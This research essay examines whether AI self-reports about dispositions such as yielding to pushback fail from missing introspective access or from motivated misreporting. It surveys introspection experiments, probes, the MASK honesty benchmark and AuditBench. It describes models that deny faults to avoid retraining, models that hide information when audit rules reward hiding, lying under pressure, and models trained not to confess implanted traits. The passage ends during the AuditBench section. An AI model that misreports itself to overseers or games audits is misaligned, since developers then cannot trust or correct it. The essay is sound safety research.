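# Distinguishing missing introspective access from motivated misreporting in AI self-reports

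## Two ways a model's report about itself can be wrong

In AI research, a self-report is a statement that an AI system makes about itself. A chatbot makes one when it gives its confidence in an answer or promises never to lie. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use the term for statements about a model's nature, inner workings or behaviour. Claims about behaviour are the easiest of these to check, because anyone with enough time can observe what the model does.

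To learn how a model behaves in some kind of situation, someone has to build the situation, run the model through it many times and grade the results. Developers would like to skip this work. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that such testing requires the most resources for long tasks in which a model uses tools or deals with several parties. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that developers would find harmful behaviour more easily if models could reliably describe what training had taught them. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) considers a different use for self-reports, as evidence on whether AI systems have experiences or desires that matter morally.

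All of these uses need the reports to be true, but they are often false. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models sometimes claim knowledge they lack and sometimes deny having knowledge they do have.

Two hypothetical chatbots, Model A and Model B, answer exam questions. Whenever an answer is correct, the user says it is wrong without giving a reason, and each model then abandons its correct answer 40% of the time. When asked how often they do this, both reply "never." Model A's error is due to missing access, because information about how often it gives in does not reach the process that produces its reply. Model B's reply is motivated misreporting. It has the information but replies "never" because the true answer would count against it and might, for instance, lead its developer to retrain it.

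The two models are invented, but both the 40% and the "never" are plausible. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model gave up correct answers under pushback 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, how often it would cave in each subject, it answered 0% for all of them.

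### What a model has to report about

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The computation depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text, and they differ from text to text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, so it can change what a model does, what it reports about itself, or both.

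The difference between weights and activations shows why a model doesn't automatically know its own tendencies. Model A's 40% describes what its weights do over thousands of conversations. When asked about it, the model has to answer from the activations of one conversation, in which nobody may have objected to anything. Some mechanism has to make the fact available in those activations, and as Blandfort and Pawar remark, the usual stages of training don't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

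Researchers can look for such information directly with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. While Model B is writing "never", a probe might read from its activations that the model's true rate is high.

The 40% is the measured rate of a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two situations in which a model changes its answer. In one, the model drops a correct answer although the user has supplied no new information. In the other, it drops a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence, as it should. Only the first counts towards the 40%.

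The wording of the objection matters too. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared eleven models when users asserted the opposite answer and when they merely challenged the answer given. The models' rankings in the two conditions were almost unrelated. So "Model A yields 40% of the time" is incomplete without what the user said, and if a question to the model omits this, the model could answer about a different kind of objection.

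### Checking a report against behaviour

The procedure that Blandfort and Pawar use for this disposition is simple enough to serve as the standard case. They take multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, with 20 questions per subject. The model answers, the user insists that another option is correct, and the model answers again. The flip rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons:

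flip rate = Pr(second answer wrong | first answer right)

Separately, they describe the situation to the model and ask in how many out of 100 situations like it the model would change its answer. The model must reply with a whole number from 0 to 100.

The signed bias is the average, over all subjects, of the rate the model reports (*ŷ*) minus the measured rate (*y*). For Models A and B it is −40 percentage points. The correlation between *ŷ* and *y* shows whether the model reports higher rates for the subjects in which it actually yields more. A model that reports 5% for algebra and 15% for law, when the true figures are 30% and 50%, gets the levels badly wrong but the order right, so it seems to have some information about its behavior. A model that answers "never" for every subject gives no order, and Blandfort and Pawar score its correlation as zero.

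The measured rate is an estimate. If the true rate is 40%, a sample of 20 exchanges has a standard error of about 11 points, and fewer than 20 exchanges count in subjects where the model gets some first answers wrong. A poor match between report and behaviour can therefore come from noise in the measured behaviour, so Blandfort and Pawar calculate how well a perfect predictor could do and discard the cases where even it would do poorly.

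A model can be wrong about a single case or about a rate. A single-case question is whether the model would keep its answer to a particular exam question if the user objected. A rate question is how often it would yield over many such questions. Suppose Model A yields 40% of the time but always predicts that it would keep its answer. It is right in 60% of single cases, but its predictions imply a rate of 0%, which is 40 points too low. Another model might correctly report a rate of 40% because the figure appeared in a document it was trained on, and still be unable to pick out a single answer that it will abandon. Its report would pass the first test that *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets for testimony about oneself, which is accuracy, but fail the second, which is that the claim should arise because it is true.

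Blandfort and Pawar suggest, as an interpretation, that rates are harder because no single run of the computation represents them. A model can predict its response to one prompt from the same activations that would produce it, so fine-tuning only needs to connect that information to the report. A rate over many situations exists in the weights as a way of responding to each input. If they are right, fine-tuning could do little more than teach the model to output a memorized number. They propose to test this with a probe that tries to predict a model's rates from its activations as it answers. This would separate information that is absent from information that is present but unreported.

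Researchers can also train a model to have a known trait, rather than measure a disposition it already has, and then check what the model reports. A model trained this way is called an implanted-trait model. For example, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tune a model to act like a dishonest car mechanic who plays down safety problems, and then ask it whether it has any unusual characteristics. Some of the models they test their method on were also trained not to confess.

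Researchers who have enough traits of known rate or known origin can run a transfer study, in which they train a model to report some dispositions accurately and then test it on dispositions left out of the training. Perez and Long proposed an early version. They would train a model on questions about itself whose answers people know, such as which inputs it accepts or how accurately it answers questions on a topic, and hold back whole categories of question for the test. The hope is that accuracy on the held-back questions would justify some trust in answers that nobody can check. Such studies have had mixed results, and how to interpret them depends on the difference between Model A and Model B.

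### Three steps from question to answer

To report accurately on itself, a model has to understand the question, access the information that answers it, and state the answer. Survey researchers describe human respondents in similar terms, but add a stage of judgment between recalling and responding. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge (a model's awareness of what it knows and can do) and self-expression (its ability to convey that faithfully), which correspond to the last two of the model's steps.

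A model asked about yielding may go wrong at the first step, when it interprets the question. It may take "abandon a correct answer" to include changing one's mind for good reasons, or think the question is about AI assistants in general. It would then give a reasonable answer to a different question from the one it was asked.

Model A understands the question and fails at the second step. It still produces a fluent answer, because a language model can continue any text, and its training data are full of people and machines describing themselves. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini, Google's model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. In the last of six steps, Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way to do. They argue that the description was most plausibly mimicry of how human writers talk about their work, with no causal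 link to the process that produced the poem. Model A's "never" may have arisen in the same way.

Model B completes the first two steps and fails at the third. The information that it yielded is available to the process that writes the reply, but the reply departs from it because of the consequences a true answer would have. None of this requires consciousness or an inner voice. "Access" means a route that information takes inside a program, so saying that Model B has access is a claim about cause and effect.

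The two models' transcripts are identical. Blandfort and Pawar point out more broadly that an invented account, a sincere self-description picked up second-hand, and a consistent misreport can all result in the same text. Their scheme divides the path from question to score into eight links, which allows for errors that fit neither Model A nor Model B.

### What depends on telling them apart

A developer who wants better reports from Model A has to improve its self-knowledge. The developer could train it on questions about itself, as Perez and Long propose, or give it access to a record of its past behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar note that a system with such a record could make accurate first-person statements without any introspective mechanism. Pressing Model A to be honest won't help, because it isn't holding anything back. It may even do harm. If training rewards admissions, Model A can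 learn to reply "often" without knowing any more about itself.

A remedy for Model B has to change its incentive to misreport or use evidence other than the report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a way to change the incentive. The model writes a separate confession, which training rewards only for honesty, so admitting that it cheated on a test or underperformed on purpose raises its reward. Perez and Long treat false reports made as a means to an end as a separate and more speculative problem. They suggest training a strong general tendency towards truthfulness, or questioning models that do not pursue long-term goals. Other evidence can come from measuring the model's behaviour or reading its activations with a probe. Improving Model B's self-knowledge would not help, because it already has the information it needs to answer.

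Observers can learn different things from the two denials, but both are equally poor evidence about yielding. Model A would reply "never" whether its true rate were 5% or 80%, and so would Model B as long as telling the truth would work against it, so an observer who hears "never" should not change their estimate of the rate. Blandfort and Pawar draw the same practical conclusion about model statements in general, that "I would not" is no reassurance.

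The two denials suggest different things about each model's other reports. Whatever keeps Model A from reporting its yielding probably also keeps it from reporting many harmless habits, and it should not matter who is asking or why. Model B may report its harmless habits very well. A developer who checked those first would have good grounds to trust the model, and would then extend that trust to the answers that least deserve it. Model B's denial is also a warning because it means that what the model tells its developer depends on what the developer will do with the answer.

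The results of a transfer study can be misread in the same way. Suppose researchers train both models to report harmless habits accurately and then ask about yielding, and both still reply "never". Model A's answer would mean that the training did not create access to that disposition. If Model B gives the same answer, practice with harmless admissions did not carry over to one it has a motive to avoid, which would not be evidence against its self-knowledge.

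In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the model was tested, Anthropic reports automated interviews with the model about its own circumstances. The concern the model expressed most often was that its self-reports might be unreliable. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model stated in 97% of cases that it could not introspect reliably, and in 74% that it might be answering positively only because of its training. The first caveat describes missing access, while the second describes a trained answer, which a model could give whether or not it had access. Both caveats are themselves self-reports, and a model could have learned to recite them from what people write about language models.

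## What counts as access to one's own disposition

Model A and Model B both report that they never yield to users, but only Model B has access to its true rate of yielding, which is 40%. Researchers have tried to define access precisely, but their definitions classify even simple cases differently.

### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compare a model with an outsider. On their definition, a model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if two conditions hold:

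1. M1 reports the fact correctly when asked.
2. A stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and gets the same question, does not report it.

A model that correctly says "I am GPT-4o" probably fails the second condition, because its name is likely to be in its training data or its prompt. The statement "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" may or may not meet it. If the training data contained many corrections of the model's arithmetic, another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

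To test for introspection, Binder and colleagues showed a model a prompt, such as an unfinished list of animals, and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to see what the model answered. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. They therefore fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of prompts and tested it on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

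For comparison, they fine-tuned a second model to predict the first, using the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

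The advantage disappeared, however, when Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would yield, switching answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own switches with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% it would get by guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's switches with 76.5% accuracy, so by the two-part definition Llama showed no introspective access to its yielding.

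Even with that verdict, Llama could still have internal access to a fact that is also easy to see from outside. GPT-4o's success shows that an outsider can learn when Llama yields, but it does not show that Llama learned it in the same way. The definition covers only knowledge that the model alone has, whereas Models A and B differ in whether they have the knowledge at all.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from other comparisons with outsiders. It cites a study of grammar by Song and colleagues, in which models' stated judgements of sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. However, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found, without fine-tuning, that models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

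### A causal link from state to report

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their definition does not require comparing the model with an outside observer. Gemini's account of how it wrote the elephant poem did not qualify because it most likely came from imitating human writers.

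Their example of a report that passes concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They told Gemini that it had such a setting and asked whether it was high or low. When the temperature was low, Gemini noted that its recent responses had been consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that the setting was low. The temperature had shaped the text that led to Gemini's answer, so the setting and the report were causally linked.

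Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that this is an inference from public text, which would support the same judgement about any other system that wrote it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* objects that the definition doesn't say what kind of causal process it requires, and some kinds clearly shouldn't count. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds the condition that the state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already produced, which would exclude the temperature case. It would also exclude a model that notices an artificially induced obsession only after reading a few of its own sentences.

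Researchers can at least test for a causal link. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) defines a report as grounded in an internal property if changing the property would change the report. Binder and colleagues ran a version of this test by taking a GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning changed how GPT-4o behaved, including on prompts outside the new training set, but included no questions about its behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

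Running the same test on Model A would mean training its yielding rate down from 40% to 10%, without mentioning the change, and asking again. If its answer were still "never", the report would not be grounded in the rate. But Model B's answer would also still be "never", so the test can't detect access in a model that has a reason to misreport its rate.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

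*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of the model's own processing. The paper illustrates the second condition with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some activation exceeds a threshold. This rule could be very accurate, and its output would depend on an internal state, but it would not represent that state as a state of the model.

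They then re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, Ji-An and colleagues ran a model on short descriptions of everyday actions and computed a number from its activations for each. They sorted the descriptions into two groups by this number, showed the model some descriptions labelled by group, and asked it to label new ones. A model that labels them correctly appears to be reading its own activations.

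However, the number can reflect something visible in the text, such as whether the action was wrong. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's initial representation of the words, before the network had processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model. They also derived the number from randomly shuffled moral labels, so it no longer tracked any obvious meaning. The new number still measured something real in the activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

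They found the same weakness in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model had to predict how strongly its own factual knowledge would persist in its processing when the prompt contradicted it, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. A classifier that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", picked the correct level out of three 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama-3-70B. On the same task for Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%.

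A model can also use the same shortcut to predict yielding. If models in general yield more on law questions than on algebra questions, a model can rank the two subjects correctly just by reading their names.

Singh and colleagues also studied concept injection, in which researchers add a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. The text stays the same, so a correct answer must depend on internal states. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a topic. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of real injections, in none of the ordinary trials, and in 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive prompt. When models had to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama-3.1-70B, under one wording, labelled 40.2% of real injections correctly and attributed 37.6% to a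 manipulated prompt. So the models may detect only that something is unusual.

Singh and colleagues use classifiers to show that success in these particular tasks doesn't require privileged access. They do not conclude that models can't introspect, and they admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation. Second-order computation is also a stricter condition than the present problem requires. If a simple internal trigger made Model A say "often" whenever its tendency to yield was strong, Model A would have the information, even if nothing in it represented the tendency as its own.

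### The definitions applied to yielding

Suppose Model A correctly reports a rate of 40%. It could have arrived at this figure in several ways, and the definitions differ on which of these count as access. The verdicts below are based on the original wording of each definition, whose authors did not discuss these cases.

| How the model arrives at "40%" | Binder and colleagues | Comșa and Shanahan | Singh and colleagues: privileged access | Singh and colleagues: second-order computation |
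|---|---|---|---|---|
| It memorized the figure from a document in its training data | No | Doubtful | Yes, if only the prompt counts as input | No |
| Its prompt contains a record of past exchanges, and it counts | No | Yes | No | No |
| It internally works out how it would respond to a typical objection | Yes, if an outsider can't match it | Yes | Yes | No |
| It has an internal representation of its own tendency and reads the figure from that | Yes, if an outsider can't match it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

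None of these rows describes Model B, which is a gap in the definitions. Binder and colleagues require the report to be accurate, and so do Comșa and Shanahan. Model B has the information but reports it falsely, so by their standards it does not introspect. Requiring accuracy is reasonable for their purpose of defining successful introspective reports, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has the information and conceals it from a model that lacks it.

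Describing Model B requires defining access by what the model would report in other circumstances. A disposition is available for report if the model would describe it accurately once the truth no longer disadvantaged it, without being given any new information about its behaviour. New information has to be excluded because a model that reports 40% after reading its own transcripts may have learned the figure from them.

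### From encoded to reportable

Information about a disposition can be present in a network in weaker ways than this. It helps to separate four grades:

- **Encoded:** the information is somewhere in the network's weights or activations. This is trivially true of the 40%, since the weights produce the behaviour.
- **Decodable:** a probe can read the information from the activations.
- **Used in behaviour:** the information affects what the model does, so that changing it changes the behaviour.
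- **Available for report:** the information can reach the model's answer when someone asks about it.

The grades aren't strictly cumulative, since a network might use information stored in a form too complicated for a simple probe to decode. The most common mistake is to infer the fourth grade directly from the second. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows why that inference fails.

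Rubin and colleagues gave a model nine numbered sentences and, while it processed them, added a vector to its activations at every word of one sentence. The vector was four times as long as the activations typically were. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered, a question it would get right 11.1% of the time by guessing. On the same trials, they tested whether a probe could identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model was about to answer. The model was OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions saved at different stages of training, so the test could be repeated on those versions.

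| Version of the model | Layer of the injection | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion words or word pieces of training | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, a probe could decode the location almost perfectly, but the model answered at chance. The model's score then rose to nearly 90% while the probe's barely changed. Training had connected information already present in the model to its answer. With only the probe's results, a researcher would have seen almost no difference between a model that couldn't report the location and one that usually could.

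The bottom row gives the result when the researchers made the injection at layer 6 instead of layer 0. (A layer is one stage of the network's computation.) The same released model then answered correctly only 37.7% of the time, so anyone who had tested only at layer 6 would have made the opposite mistake and underestimated what the model could report.

Even when the network was untrained and its weights were random, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. An untrained network has not learned anything about itself, but a large disturbance at one point spreads to later points as the network computes, and a probe can learn to recognize its traces. The researchers also trained the probe on 288 labelled trials at a time, while the model had to answer without any examples. Rubin and colleagues add that even a successful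 probe doesn't show that the model uses the features the probe has found.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a state that reaches the third grade but not the fourth. Ferrara took a direction that earlier researchers had linked to descriptions of pain, added it to the activations of several open models, and asked the models what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet across the models, a probe could tell the pain direction from a similar one for sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The direction also affected behaviour. Given a choice between turning on a desk lamp and deleting a user's photographs, Qwen2.5-32B chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time with the pain direction added, and 16% to 29% of the time with the sadness direction.

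Motivated misreporting or a trained habit of denying feelings could produce the same pattern. Ferrara repeated the test on Qwen models with an added component that removes this habit, and they still didn't name the pain. But after training on 80 tasks, two smaller models reported the state correctly on every new task. That fits missing access better than concealment, although training that rewards the right answer could also stop a model from concealing a state it could already access.

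Given these results, if a probe read a rate of 40% from Model B's activations while the model wrote "never", that would show only that the information is decodable. The information might not even be about Model B. A probe trained to predict how often the model yields in each academic subject could do well by recognizing the subject, because in Blandfort and Pawar's data, the average yielding rate of other models predicts a model's own rates across subjects with a correlation of 0.67. The probe would therefore need to beat a classifier given only the question, which is the control that Singh and colleagues used.

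### Whether there is a rate to access

Ferrara's pain direction and Rubin and colleagues' altered sentence are both present in the activations while the model answers, but a rate of 40% may not be. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that no single forward pass, meaning one run of the model's computation, represents such a rate.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model yields in a particular exchange *x*. Its yielding rate is the average of *p*(*x*) over many exchanges:

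rate = average of *p*(*x*) over all exchanges *x* of the relevant kind

When a user objects, the model has to compute something close to *p*(*x*), the probability that it yields in that exchange, because it is about to yield or not. It doesn't have to compute the average across exchanges. The weights determine that average without it being written down anywhere, just as a coin's shape determines its long-run frequency of heads.

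If this is right, Model A can't report the figure because it has never computed it, not because its access is blocked. Fine-tuning could connect Ferrara's pain state to a report, but Model A has no figure to connect. That would explain why training models to predict single responses barely improves their reports of rates. Under the same hypothesis, Model B could conceal a figure learned from a document, or rougher information such as "I would give in here", but not a rate it had never computed.

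One objection is that a model could simulate itself, which Binder and colleagues suggest as the mechanism behind their results. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first compute "Fuji" internally and then pick out the "u". When asked how often it yields, it could likewise simulate a typical exchange, compute its probability of giving in, and report that probability as its rate.

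Whether this works depends on where the 40% comes from. If the model has a 40% chance of yielding on every question, one simulated exchange gives the right answer. If it always yields on 40% of questions and never on the rest, one exchange gives either 0% or 100%. The model would then have to simulate many exchanges and average them, and even with five the standard error would be about 22 percentage points. A model can also simulate only so much without writing anything down. The models Binder and colleagues tested failed to predict properties of their own long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

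Naphade and colleagues give the objection some support. They had models reason in writing about an ethical dilemma ten times and recorded the choices. Then they asked the models to predict, without any written reasoning, the choice they would reach. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemma did. So a model can sometimes predict the result of a computation much longer than one forward pass. But in a different model, they found that asking for a prediction spread attention over more of the text, so the request may simply have led the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. Each prediction also concerned a single dilemma, not a rate over many.

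An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described by Singh and colleagues, raises a different challenge. The researchers trained two models to choose products for 100 imaginary people, each of whom cared about five features to different, randomly chosen degrees. The training data contained only the choices. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights actually driving their choices. These weights govern many choices, so a model can learn to report a general tendency that no one has stated. Blandfort and Pawar could reply that a weight is easier to find than a rate because the model has to apply it in every choice.

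Fine-tuning may also leave a disposition in the activations more directly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* cites evidence that fine-tuning can amount to adding a simple vector to the activations. If training had made a model yield by adding such a vector, the vector would be present in every forward pass. The model might then be able to report that it tends to yield, though probably not that it does so 40% of the time.

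Blandfort and Pawar propose three tests of their hypothesis that need only the model's answers:

- **Aggregate or average.** Show the model all the questions in a subject and ask for its overall yielding rate, or ask about each question separately and average the predictions. The information is the same, so if the difficulty lies in averaging, the overall estimate should be worse.
- **Simulate first.** Make the model write out its answer to a question before predicting its behaviour. If this helps, the model is able to simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.
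- **Train and swap.** Train one copy of a model to report rates and another to predict single responses, then test each on the other's task. The hypothesis predicts almost no transfer in either direction.

Better accuracy on the second test would not show that the model had internal access to its rate beforehand, because once the model has written out its behaviour, an outsider could read the text and make the same prediction.

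The probe they propose would be a more direct test. If it finds nothing, the rate may be absent, or the probe may have been too simple or applied to the wrong layer. If it outperforms a classifier given only the question, that would count against the hypothesis, because a single pass would then contain some information about the rate. The model might still be unable to report that information, as OLMo was early in its training.

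## What counts as misreporting a disposition the model can access

Model B has access to its yielding rate and still replies "never". A false reply from a model with access is not always motivated misreporting, because its cause may have nothing to do with consequences. The term applies when three conditions hold:

1. **Access.** Information about the disposition can reach the process that writes the report.
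2. **Departure.** The report differs from that information.
3. **Cost-dependence.** The report would match the information if the true answer carried no cost.

A report is a departure if it differs from the information the model has, which may be wrong. If Model B had information that its rate was 20%, a reply of "never" would be a departure even if that figure were wrong.

A single test could show both that Model B has access and that its misreport depends on what is at stake. Its developer would remove the stakes, add no new information, and see whether the reply changes to "about 40%". But a model with access could keep denying the disposition when nothing is at stake, so showing access sometimes requires a looser test. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, describe one from earlier work by Casademunt and colleagues. Under that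 test, a model counts as knowing something if it sometimes reports it under some conditions, even though it usually censors it.

A true answer can have several kinds of unwanted consequences. It might lead a developer to retrain or withdraw the model, or lower the score that a user or an automated grader gives the reply. It might embarrass a company that has told the model to write a reassuring press statement, or expose a goal that the model can pursue only while nobody knows about it. The consequence doesn't have to be real, as long as the prospect of it influences the reply. Model B might misreport to avoid retraining even if its developer had no plan to retrain it.

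### Motives without conscious intent

The three conditions concern what the model would report in other circumstances, which researchers can test by changing the circumstances. Unlike most definitions of lying, they do not mention an intention to make someone believe a falsehood.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A verifier can check only some of these ratings. To check one, it replaces that part of the input several times and records the fraction of replacements that change the answer. The model loses points equal to the squared difference between its rating and this fraction.

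Suppose replacing one part changes the answer half the time. With three replacements, the measured fraction can't be exactly 0.5, so a truthful rating of 0.5 loses about 0.08 points on average when the verifier checks it. If the verifier mostly checks the parts the model rates as important, the model can avoid this loss by rating every part zero. The truthful rating scores best when the verifier chooses which parts to check without regard to the ratings.

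When Zhang and colleagues spelled out the payoffs, five commercial models switched almost deterministically between hiding and truthful reporting as the audit rule changed. The change in incentives caused the switch, whether or not the models intended anything. The experiment is weaker evidence of introspective access, because a model can choose a policy of truthful reporting without knowing which parts of the input influenced it. It also doesn't show whether models would work out such payoffs unprompted.

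Other researchers already use "motivated" loosely enough to cover models, though one might object that having a motive requires wanting something, and a program can give different outputs in different circumstances without wanting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compares models that justify an answer without disclosing the bias behind it to people engaged in motivated reasoning. A model could do that without any access to its bias, so the three conditions are stricter.

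The objection is strongest when the misreporting is a crude reflex. Training might teach a model to deny faults when a question sounds like an accusation but not when it sounds harmless. Such a model could meet all three conditions without representing any consequence. I think the practical purpose justifies choosing to include it, since a developer could get a true answer from the model by changing what the question appears to put at stake. Anyone who reserves "motive" for creatures with desires can use the term "stakes-dependent misreporting" instead.

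### Strategy, habit, refusal, role-play and omission

Several kinds of reply can keep a disposition hidden, and most of them fail at least one condition.

| Kind of reply | Example | Access | Departure | Cost-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context strategy | The model works out during the conversation that the truth could lead to retraining, and replies "never" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained denial | Training rewarded the reply "never", and the model now gives it whatever is at stake | Possibly | Yes, if it has access | No |
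| Refusal | "I can't discuss my own behaviour" | Possibly | No | Does not arise |
| Open role-play | A user asks for a stubborn robot, and the robot boasts that it never gives in | Possibly | No, because nobody takes it as a report | Does not arise |
| Omission | The model lists its strengths and weaknesses and leaves out yielding | Possibly | No, unless it presents the list as complete | Does not arise |

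Trained denial is the hardest to separate from strategy because the model may have learned to deny when training penalized admissions. A strategic denial depends on the penalty for admitting at the time of the answer, so a promise of no consequences can change it. A habit of denial may survive that promise, and the developer would have to train it away.

A model might also refuse to answer, or leave something out, because the truth would count against it. It has then withheld a report rather than given a false one, and the listener knows that the question is still open. Role-play stops being harmless when the audience can't tell it is role-play, as when a model writes false figures into a real grant application because its instructions cast it as a loyal employee.

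### How MASK separates lying from error

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that puts a version of the three conditions into practice for facts about the world. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt places the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with some other aim. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. A second language model reads off the value that each reply asserts, and a program compares the values:

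- **Lie:** the statement under pressure differs from the belief the model expressed without pressure.
- **Error:** the belief expressed without pressure differs from the truth.

Ren and colleagues classify a model as inaccurate but honest if it wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4% and repeats this under pressure. If a model's answers to neutral prompts contradict one another, they treat it as having no belief. They put evasive replies in a separate category and count neither case as a lie. They exclude omissions and obviously fictional settings.

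Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Those models are now old, but it still matters to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), and a test that measured only accuracy would not have shown the decline in honesty.

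As a check, Ren and colleagues tried to remove the pressure after GPT-4o replied, for instance by taking it out of its assigned persona, and asked whether its reply had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or lying. This fits the idea that a model's reports change when telling the truth has a downside, though the pressure prompts do more than add a downside. Some give the model a job to do for someone else, so it may lie because it is following instructions. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into the scenarios and don't test for it separately.

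The method depends on a neutral question that puts nothing at stake. Such a question is easy to write about the poverty rate but much harder to write about a model's own faults. Even when asked plainly how often it yields, Model B already has a reason to reply "never". It would give that reply all three times, and again under pressure. MASK's procedure would then find a stable belief and a matching statement, classify the false reply as an honest error, and fail to distinguish Model B from Model A.

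Neutral answers about oneself can also be distorted without any motive. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, a model asked a generic question about itself tends to fall back on claims such as "I am helpful and harmless", which they trace to extensive character training. Indirect questions help less here than they do with facts. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when someone asks the way to the capital, but an indirect question about yielding may still look like a question about a fault. Tests that make a fault easier to admit assume instead that the ordinary answer may be distorted, and try to remove the reason for the distortion.

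### AuditBench: models trained not to confess

If researchers implant the disposition themselves, they at least know which self-reports would be true. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 concerning traits in *AuditBench*. Some models defer to users even when the users are wrong, much like Models A and B, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each trait in two ways and trained against confession in two ways, making 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. All start from Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

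The first method of implanting a trait trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second trained the model on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the trait. The models often confessed to the trait afterwards, so the researchers trained them further. An automated interrogator questioned a different model, a version of Claude Sonnet instructed to act as PRISM-4 and show the trait. Whenever that model confessed, a language model rewrote the reply to remove the admission. The researchers trained half of the 56 models to imitate the rewritten replies. The other half also received the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and they confessed less.

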